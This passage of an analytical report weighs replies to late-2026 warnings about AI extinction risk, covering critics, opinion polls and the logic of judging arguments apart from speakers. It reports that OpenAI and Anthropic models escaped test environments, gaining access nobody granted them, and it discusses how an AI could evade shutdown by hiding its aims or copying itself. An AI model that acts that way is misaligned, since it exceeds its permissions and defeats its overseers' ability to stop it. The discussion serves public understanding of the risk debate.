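In November, Anthropic sold its shares, and its value rose above $2 trillion. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, remarked that the new investors could not say Amodei hadn't warned them. The warnings did not scare investors away. Nobody knows whether they attracted any, because there is no way to observe what the shares would have sold for if Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had kept quiet.

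People who play down the danger can profit too. In September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI runs on, dismissed Hinton's estimate as based on neither science nor research, and said that a number is not scientific just because a scientist gives it. His objection to the number is still fair, and Hinton partly conceded it in his October reply, which DoNews reported. Hinton said he was not making a prediction but conveying that something very serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. The comparison explains why a 10% risk would matter, but it is not evidence for the 10% figure.

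### Ball on expertise and framing

Ball responded to the dispute in two articles, both questioning whether working in AI qualifies someone to predict human extinction. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), published on 14 September, he complained that journalists were badly equipped to question such claims. He said nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number, which looked to Ball "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to that summer's Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything more, since any newspaper reader could have told the same story.

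He was right that the answer did not require inside knowledge, but a public example can still be relevant. The incident is a small-scale case of the third premise, since the model gained access that nobody had given it while pursuing an assigned goal.

Ball's better objection comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This is a good reason not to treat the incident as proof that AI can defeat competent security, but it is less reassuring about the companies. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar escapes about a week apart, so more than one laboratory was careless, and the careful argument does not depend on operators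 always being attentive.

Ball also objected to the language people used about the incident. News reports said the model had "gone rogue", and Amodei wrote about AI agents as though they were a natural phenomenon like a virus. Ball thinks this draws attention away from the companies that made the choices. He developed the point in October, arguing that the real counter-argument is about framing rather than probabilities. He wrote that the industry has set the terms of debate for years and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

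This is a plausible account of how the press treats technology companies, but it doesn't address the premises of the careful argument. A dangerous machine is just as dangerous when a company is fully to blame for it. Ball's point about expertise is a stronger reply, because the four premises belong to different fields. A pretraining researcher may know a lot about what training does to a model but very little about how an army or a power grid would respond to an attack.

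In 2018 Brooks objected that the people who worried about AI had never worked in it. Ball's position is nearly the reverse. The summary above his September article reads, "Working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators, not more." These are two critics with different views, so neither contradicts himself, but very few jobs would qualify someone to give a warning that both would accept.

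### Marcus on the premises

Marcus began by defending Coxon. He wrote that some people, apparently on the political right, were trying to "assassinate Coxon's character", and that one thread had called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus called for nuance, since some of Coxon's claims were true and others speculative, and Coxon was in a position to know about some of them but not an expert on others. Marcus thought the most valuable part of Coxon's thread was its evidence of the state of mind inside the companies.

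He then disputed the conclusion. He did not believe that machines were trying to take over the world, or soon would be. He did not think they were superintelligent yet, though he expected that they eventually would be. He also mentioned the possibility of unplugging them. Even if the other side were right on all of these points, he argued, someone would still have to explain how a hostile superintelligence would kill every person. He had never seen anyone from the movement do so with sophistication, and he faulted its members for knowing nothing about how wars work. The best attempt he knew was Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he found its account of the extinction itself unconvincing.

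Many warnings, including Hubinger's, have this gap. Killing all humans is much harder than defeating them, because people are numerous and spread over the whole planet. But existential risk includes more than extinction, so a proponent can concede Marcus's point about extinction and still defend most of the case. Christiano's statement, for example, was about losing control, not about everyone dying. Marcus's doubts about the machines' motives matter more to the careful argument, and those doubts depend partly on how soon he thinks the danger might come.

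Marcus also thinks that a decade of such warnings has done harm by enriching the leading AI companies and concentrating power in them, while none of the safety research the movement has paid for has solved the central problem. The complaint this report examines comes from people who regret the soundbites of 2014 and say the warnings made the public dismiss the danger. Marcus says instead that investors took the warnings seriously and drew the wrong conclusion.

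### Newport on what the companies can build

The computer scientist Cal Newport questioned whether anyone can build the systems Coxon and Hubinger feared. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, that nobody knows how to do it or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. The companies reply that their models will work out how to build better versions of themselves. Newport regards this as a rhetorical device that futurists have used since the 1960s to avoid technical details.

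He also argued that chasing superintelligence can do damage even if nobody ever reaches it, because people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the harm they cause along the way. He compared OpenAI's hacking experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would get through without crashing. He expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and concluded that the companies were "far too weird" to behave reasonably and that someone should intervene.

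In the comments, one reader objected that early in 2026 the best models could not score above 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning that does not rely on language, and that by September they had completely solved it. Another commenter replied that success on a test is not the same as success in the world, and Newport might say the same. But he did not say which technical innovations are missing, so it is hard to know what would change his mind. Brooks had at least given examples in 2014. Another reader pointed out that large numbers of fast-moving agents could do immense harm to banks and communications without being superintelligent. This supports Newport's second point but makes his first less reassuring.

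Newport directs his remark about weirdness at the speakers, but he uses it to argue that they should be regulated, not ignored. He and Coxon disagree about what the companies can build, but both think the companies are behaving irresponsibly.

### The replies by target

| Reply | About the speakers | About the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that Marcus describes | Coxon is a Democratic operative or an entry-level employee | None |
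| Tenbarge | Six weeks at Anthropic; the industry uses doom as hype | Coxon does not specify how AI would kill everyone |
| Seymour in Jacobin | Insiders are promoting their own importance | Talk of extinction distracts from present damage |
| Serazio | Warnings help to sell AI, intentionally or not | The risks can be real |
| Huang | None | Hinton's estimate has no scientific basis |
| Ball | Sincere, but experts in the wrong thing | The number is baseless; the escape was a security failure |
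| Marcus | Defends Coxon; the movement ignores its own effects | Disputes goals, present capability and the route to extinction |
| Newport | Too weird to act reasonably | Current companies cannot build superintelligence |

These are prominent replies, not a random sample, so counting them would not show whether dismissal became more or less common after 2023. They do show that some critics still focused on the speaker even when the speaker had better credentials. Complaints that the speaker knew nothing about AI mostly gave way to complaints about money and the wrong kind of expertise. Substantive replies also appeared, often from the same critics and in the same articles, much as they had between 2014 and 2019.

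Expertise mattered to some listeners. Senator Bernie Sanders told *Newsnight* that when the experts are saying this, you would have to be a "moron" not to listen. Ball complained that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best, a complaint nobody could have made about coverage of Musk and the AI researchers who disliked him. But the thread also appeared weeks after two companies had admitted that their models had broken out of tests, and shortly before two very large share sales. Expertise, the admissions and the share sales could each have drawn attention to Coxon, and we can't tell from a single case how much each mattered.

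### Politics and public opinion

Politicians responded quickly, but with meetings and demands rather than laws. Hinton addressed a briefing for senators at the US Capitol on 16 September. The same day, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. On 29 September, President Trump met AI executives, including Amodei, at the White House.

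The polls from that month look dramatic, but most of them asked different questions.

| Poll | Finding |
|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| Poll in Common Dreams, mid-September 2026 | 63% feared that AI could end humanity |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September 2026 | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
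| Quinnipiac, 30 September 2026 | 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March |

The higher figures in the first three rows may only reflect easier questions, not a rise of 20 points in a year, because a person can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. The 2025 figure, from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), shows that a majority already took the possibility seriously before Coxon was known outside the field. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll that also found a majority who believed AI could destroy humanity. Answers to the only repeated question in the table hardly changed, although it concerned daily life and not extinction. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after that week's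 warnings.

Most people wanted caution in AI development but not a halt. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it.

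Opinion may also be dividing along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the latest figures. The change took three years, so Coxon's thread can't explain most of it. But it suggests that the people who heard Coxon described as a Democratic operative were more ready to sort warnings about AI by party than the audience of 2014 had been.

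Many people who distrust AI companies still worry about the dangers the companies warn of, even though the charge that these warnings are marketing implies they have a reason to discount them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The two figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% held both views.

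## How to judge the argument apart from the speaker

Someone can distrust the heads of AI companies and still share their fear of AI. Trust matters when a speaker offers testimony, which is a claim that listeners accept on the speaker's word. It matters much less when the speaker offers an argument, because listeners can check the steps themselves. Most warnings about AI contain both. When Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, he was giving testimony about his own opinion. The reasoning that a machine can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off is an argument, and its strength doesn't depend on whether Hubinger, Musk or a schoolchild makes it.

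### Why a full argument can replace an authority

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from Charles, a 14-year-old delinquent. Arthur reasonably gives Barry's claim a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%. Barry and Charles then present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out. Barry now has at most a small advantage, because his reputation mattered as a sign that he had good reasons, and Arthur can now see the reasons themselves.

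The technical name for this is screening off. Suppose a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should say 90%, and learning that it is night should not change that answer. Yudkowsky treats expert opinion in the same way. Experts believe a claim because they have seen arguments for it, so for a listener who knows those arguments:

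P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The equation holds only if the listener understands the argument and has heard all of it. One commenter objected that people often publish only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, and he concedes in the essay that authority never becomes completely irrelevant, because an expert is more likely to know of any contrary evidence and judging a step may require intuitions that take decades to develop. The evidence on global warming is so vast that he thought laypeople would do even worse by checking it themselves than by choosing an authority to trust. Seventeen years later, another commenter added that popular cranks benefit from audiences who wrongly think they can follow the technical details.

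Relying on authority can also go wrong when the experts have no argument to pass on. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an opinion piece in New Scientist, an AI researcher says he or she knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed other researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher concluded that their lack of worry was mainly cultural and historical. Several rounds of hype had failed, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if the field succeeded. This is one person's account, and Brooks, at least, had reasons. But anyone who defers to a field's lack of concern assumes that the field has examined the question.

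### When the speaker matters

An ad hominem is a reply aimed at the person arguing rather than at the argument. It isn't always a fallacy. The philosopher Douglas Walton held that a person's character and motives can be relevant when a case depends on that person's credibility. A barrister may tell a jury that a witness has lied under oath, because the jury has only the witness's word for what happened. But pointing out that somebody paid for the other side's closing speech doesn't answer it, because the jurors can judge the speech for themselves.

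By this standard, Calo's complaint that Musk, Hawking and Bostrom had no formal training in AI is a fair reason to give little weight to their predictions, but it is not a reply to Bostrom's reasoning about goals.

Motives are harder to classify, because they can affect what an argument leaves out. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* (2023) gives the example of Alice, who is trying to convince a sceptic, Bob, that AI is an existential risk. Alice stands to gain status or donations if Bob believes her, so he should suspect that she has picked the evidence that suits her. That suspicion is sensible, but it is a reason to look for missing evidence, not to reject the evidence Alice has shown him. Bob should also be suspicious of a chip manufacturer who tells him AI is safe.

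Foolish supporters are weaker evidence against an idea than they seem. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that even the strongest idea will attract some weak advocates, so refuting them proves nothing about the idea. Yudkowsky gives the example of flying-saucer cults, which are embarrassing but count as evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress such cults.

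Alexander (2011), in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, thought this went too far. Suppose one respected Mormon archaeologist claims to have found that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and another claims that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. Alexander would pay more attention to the claim about Zulus, because Mormons already have a religious reason to believe the one about Israelites. If many Mormons turned out to believe the Zulu claim for religious reasons too, he would lose interest in it. But he says a religious motive can only cancel the weight of the archaeologist's testimony, and can't make the claim less likely than it was before anyone asserted it.

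Knowing that many people fear machines because of films is a reason to give less weight to the next person who simply says they are afraid of AI. Alexander's lower limit has an exception, though. A commenter pointed out that if many people have tried hard to find evidence for a claim and found very little, the evidence probably doesn't exist. This is the same inference from silence as in the example of the maths teacher's letter about James, and it is weak when the people searching know AI only from films.

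### Experts outside their field

Hawking was famous for physics, so we need to ask how much an expert's opinion is worth on another subject. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Epistemic trespassers are experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence, the skill or both. Ballantyne's main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Studies found that they could not, but vitamin C manufacturers funded his campaign and made fortunes.

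Hawking and Musk look like trespassers on this definition, but so do many of their critics. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. One example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Whether AI could cause human extinction is also a hybridized question, because it involves machine learning, computer security, economics and war. Roboticists and physicists are therefore trespassing equally when they answer it confidently, whether they say yes or no.

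Ballantyne allows that people can reasonably investigate a question in another field even when they can't reasonably hold a confident opinion about it, and he does not conclude that they should keep quiet. Some kinds of criticism may not involve trespassing. Ballantyne notes that Socrates didn't need to know the trades of eminent Athenians to show that they contradicted themselves. Similarly, a reader who has never trained an AI system can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.

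*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, describes Ballantyne's essay as a long argument that people should stay in their intellectual lane, and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The description overlooks what Ballantyne says about investigation, but the question is a good one for AI. No established profession studies human extinction by machines, so outsiders can dispute any group's claim to sole authority over the subject, whether the group is AI researchers or AI safety organisations.

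### Premises that listeners cannot check

Separating testimony from argument helps least with a number such as Hubinger's. He gave no calculation that others could follow, and even Hinton, who defended the number, admitted that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Listeners have to judge the number partly on trust, so the forecaster's record is legitimate evidence.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes a legitimate argument about a person. It describes an impression, formed from reading Yudkowsky's old material, of a career guided at each stage by some dramatic and confident belief about technology. The older beliefs had turned out to be wrong, and the unresolved ones looked overconfident. It contrasts this impression with repeated claims that Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good track record. Such a history is relevant to deciding how far to defer to Yudkowsky's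 estimates, but it would be irrelevant as a reply to his reasoning about why a machine might avoid shutdown.

An invented example shows how much such evidence should matter. Suppose a listener has examined the first three premises of the careful argument and gives each a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold. The listener can't judge the fourth premise, that a sufficiently capable system could succeed, and would give it 0.2 without advice. An expert gives it 0.6.

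| How the listener treats the expert | Probability of the fourth premise | Probability that all four hold |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trust | 0.6 | 31% |
| Half weight | 0.4 | 20% |
| No trust | 0.2 | 10% |

Discrediting the expert lowers the estimate from 31% to 10% but can't lower it further, because the remaining 10% never depended on the expert.

Credentials are also little help when experts disagree. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* observes that Hinton's and LeCun's assessments differ so much that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Both men have outstanding records in AI research, so a listener needs some other way to choose between their views.

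### The case for dismissal without reading

All this assumes the listener has time to examine the argument. The best defence of people who dismissed AI risk without reading about it is that nobody can investigate every alarming claim. Krueger points out in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* that even hearing an idea out takes time away from something else. The size of a predicted disaster can't be enough reason to listen, since anyone could then demand attention by making up a bigger one. So people rely on rules of thumb, and Krueger lists eight that would lead a sensible person to ignore warnings of an AI takeover. The rules are good in general, but they don't all fit AI equally well.

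| Rule of thumb | How well it fits AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ignore outsiders who lack expertise | Badly; prominent AI researchers now give the same warning |
| Ignore ideas from science fiction | Poorly; the careful argument does not rely on the films |
| People who predict technological doom are usually wrong | Fairly well, though no survivor could record a correct prediction of extinction |
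| Ask for a concrete account of how it would happen | Well for extinction, as Marcus argues; less well for loss of control |
| Ignore what nobody can test | Partly; researchers can study present systems but not a superintelligence |
| Distrust extreme claims | Well, as a reason to start with a low probability |
| Distrust claims that don't match experience with real systems | Less well since a model escaped from its test environment |
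| Don't work on problems that are too far off | Much less well than in 2014 |

Krueger thinks machine learning researchers should not refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect. But he is unsure whether they have any duty to consider it "if they've only seen a few headlines about Elon". On this view, the researchers who ignored Musk did nothing wrong at first. If they were at fault, it was for declining to look at a better argument when somebody later offered them one.

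The rules also persuade some people who know the subject. A commenter from the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research on AI safety, found six of the eight compelling even after learning the arguments. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* goes further and praises intelligent people for not acting on certain arguments that they can't refute. One is Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. The essay's author had never heard a coherent reply to it, but had also never met anyone who fully accepted it. Clever reasoning often contains mistakes that nobody has found yet, so a listener who can't find one may still be right to hesitate.

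*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* offers a statistical defence of the rule about science fiction. Good stories spread whether or not they are true, while false ideas that make dull stories tend to disappear. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of ideas about the future are true, whether or not they appear in science fiction. Suppose also that people hear every idea that appears in science fiction, but only half of the other true ideas and a tenth of the other false ones. Then 10% of the ideas they know from science fiction are true, compared with about 36% of the other ideas they hear. Learning that an idea such as killer robots comes from science fiction should therefore lower their confidence in it, but only to the 10% they would give any idea about the future, because appearing in fiction isn't evidence against an idea.

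The same post appeals to history. The total value of what humans consume has tended to rise for 12,000 years, through all kinds of disasters, so perhaps it will keep rising. But the post acknowledges that the curve it fits to this growth gives no predictions for 2047 or later. In the comments, the author estimated the risk at about 99% if Yudkowsky's account of AI were certainly right, and about 60% after allowing for the possibility that it is wrong. Even a defender of the view that the whole idea is ridiculous could not get that estimate down to a negligible risk.

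Several commenters replied that such rules are reasonable for deciding what to read, but that people who have read the arguments should either find a real flaw or take them more seriously. This is mostly right, though the rules do have some bearing on truth. A listener who hasn't read anything yet needs a starting estimate, and how alarming predictions have usually turned out is a good basis for one. Once the listener has examined the argument, its details should matter more. Ballantyne's distinction between investigating a question and holding a confident opinion about it also applies to people who dismiss the warnings. Lack of time justifies saying "I haven't looked into it", but not writing an article that tells the public there is nothing to fear.

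### Popular objections rebuilt as premises

Readers who have time can restate an argument as numbered premises, which separates it from whoever made it and exposes missing steps. The philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues did this for three popular objections in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*. They drew on remarks by well-known critics but did not attribute the restated arguments to anyone.

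The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today. Its first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment. They noted that California's governor signed bills about deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They judged the argument largely unsupported, and experiments on headlines also suggest that it is. But their evidence on politicians comes from only a few cases, and they accept that some distraction is possible.

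According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness and gullibility. Since we already have good reasons to guard against those failings, the argument goes, we need not spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human failings would prevent many harms, but they see a dilemma in the premise that every existential risk from AI requires a human failing. If "failing" has a narrow meaning, the premise may be false, because several careful research groups could together create a danger that none created alone. If it covers any decision that leads to harm, the premise is true of every technology and doesn't help us decide what to do. Working out which failings matter most might also require studying the scenarios that, on this view, we can neglect.

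The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument lists points at which people could prevent a disaster. They could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, or shut it down. Swoboda and colleagues think anyone relying on the later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence, which could copy itself or become so essential to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but people would have to recognise that a system is dangerous before finishing it, and then agree not to finish it. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

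Their reply to the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds humans in nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. Such a machine would be hard to stop almost by definition. The reply is weaker if dangerous systems turn out to be better than people at some things and worse at others. The Checkpoints argument also has a gap, which is easy to see in the numbered version. It concludes that humans *can* prevent a catastrophe, but it would need another premise to show that they *will*.

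One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. That is a reason to check whether the paper leaves out evidence that helps the critics, but it doesn't affect whether the dilemma about human failings is sound.

### Where the two sides part

Swoboda and colleagues chose their arguments by hand. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments from nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them about AI. Two models independently identified each guest's conclusions and premises, and a third compared their answers and produced a final version. The models labelled every premise as a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a value judgement or a definition. They also supplied premises the speaker had left unstated,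 and about three quarters of the conclusions needed at least one of these.

The researchers compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true. The researchers then used models to look for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
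|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems will block attacks by bad ones, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software that never has a bug, and there would be no second chance. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure, and neither question depends on talk of demons or on anyone's credentials.

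Koçak and colleagues did not judge whose premises were true. Their results also depend on the models' inferences about what speakers left unsaid, which could make a poor argument look better than it was. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they compared the arguments with summaries that models had also written, and their check did not cover the later step of finding disagreements. One interviewer chose the guests, so they don't represent experts in general. However, the paper cites a separate project in which opposing experts worked together for months. Those experts hardly changed their minds, but the project also traced their differences to forecasts and causes rather than morals.

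These findings make the problem of trust more serious, because forecasts and claims about causes are among the hardest premises for a layperson to check. They also show where more evidence could help. Seeing how AI develops can narrow a dispute about how fast it will improve, which insulting a speaker can't do.

Grace looks for gaps in the case for AI risk, as Swoboda and colleagues did with the dismissals. For many of these gaps in the case, Grace describes what the world might look like if the gap is real. Besides the objections about goals, Grace questions whether superior intelligence would be enough to overpower humanity. Humans dominate other animals through shared knowledge and cooperation as well as individual intelligence. People with powerful AI tools might also be able to compete with independent AI agents. Grace then applies the whole argument to corporations, which pursue goals,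 can do things no individual can, and don't perfectly share human values. If the argument implies that corporations would destroy humanity too, it may be flawed, since they have not. This is a useful test, but corporations, unlike AI, depend on human workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A proponent has to show that this difference, or another one, is large enough to matter.

### Musk's demon and Schmidt's off switch

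The same method works on a single remark, such as Musk's comment at MIT about the man who wrongly believes he can control a demon.

| Premise | Did Musk supply it? | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| People are building AI that could become more powerful than they are | By implication | More plausible than in 2014 |
| The builders are sure that they can control it | Yes, in the figure of the man | Doubtful now; Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence |
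| People in that position are often wrong | Yes, but only from stories | Needs real examples |
| An AI that nobody controls would do enormous harm | No; the demon's malice takes its place | Missing |

The first three premises support the modest conclusion that the public should not rely on the builders' confidence. This is a reasonable argument for the regulatory oversight Musk favoured in the same answer. It no longer needs the second premise, because builders who admit they lack a plan give the public a more direct reason for oversight. The AI model that escaped because OpenAI had left it a route to the internet is a real example of misplaced confidence and supports the third premise, which stories about demons do not.

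Musk's larger claim, that AI is probably our biggest existential threat, is unsupported. It requires the fourth premise and a comparison with nuclear war and pandemics that he did not make. The reasoning about goals and resources could replace the demon's malice as the explanation for the danger, but that reasoning comes from Omohundro and Bostrom, not from Musk.

Readers can apply the same process to a popular dismissal. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, responded to the idea that AI might exterminate humanity by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?", as quoted by Swoboda and colleagues. He added that people would then turn the computers off. In the headline of its report, ZDNET told readers to ignore Musk's fears because "He's no computer scientist", but Schmidt's answer contains an argument that doesn't depend on who Musk is.

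| Premise | Did Schmidt supply it? | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| People would notice that an AI was becoming dangerous | Yes | Likely if it acts openly; doubtful if it hides its aims |
| They would notice in time | No | Depends on how fast it acts and how closely people watch |
| They would decide to switch it off | Yes | Less certain if hospitals, banks or armies depend on it |
| Switching it off would work | No | Likely for a system in one place; doubtful if it has copied itself |

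All four premises are plausible for a slow, conspicuous machine in a single data centre, so the argument is a good reply to some stories about AI. The escape from OpenAI's test environment supports part of the argument, because the operators could have switched the model off, as Mitchell noted, but it undermines another part, because they weren't paying attention.

Schmidt's conclusion also has to hold for every dangerous system anyone ever builds. If 100 such systems appeared, and people had an independent 99% chance of stopping each one in time, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. A single failure might not cause extinction, so this is not an estimate of that risk. But "we would turn it off" has to be true almost without exception to justify ignoring the danger.

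Schmidt said in 2023 that AI does pose an existential risk, although he was mainly worried about malicious use. His change of mind doesn't affect any of the four premises in the table, though people who trust his judgement may find it significant.
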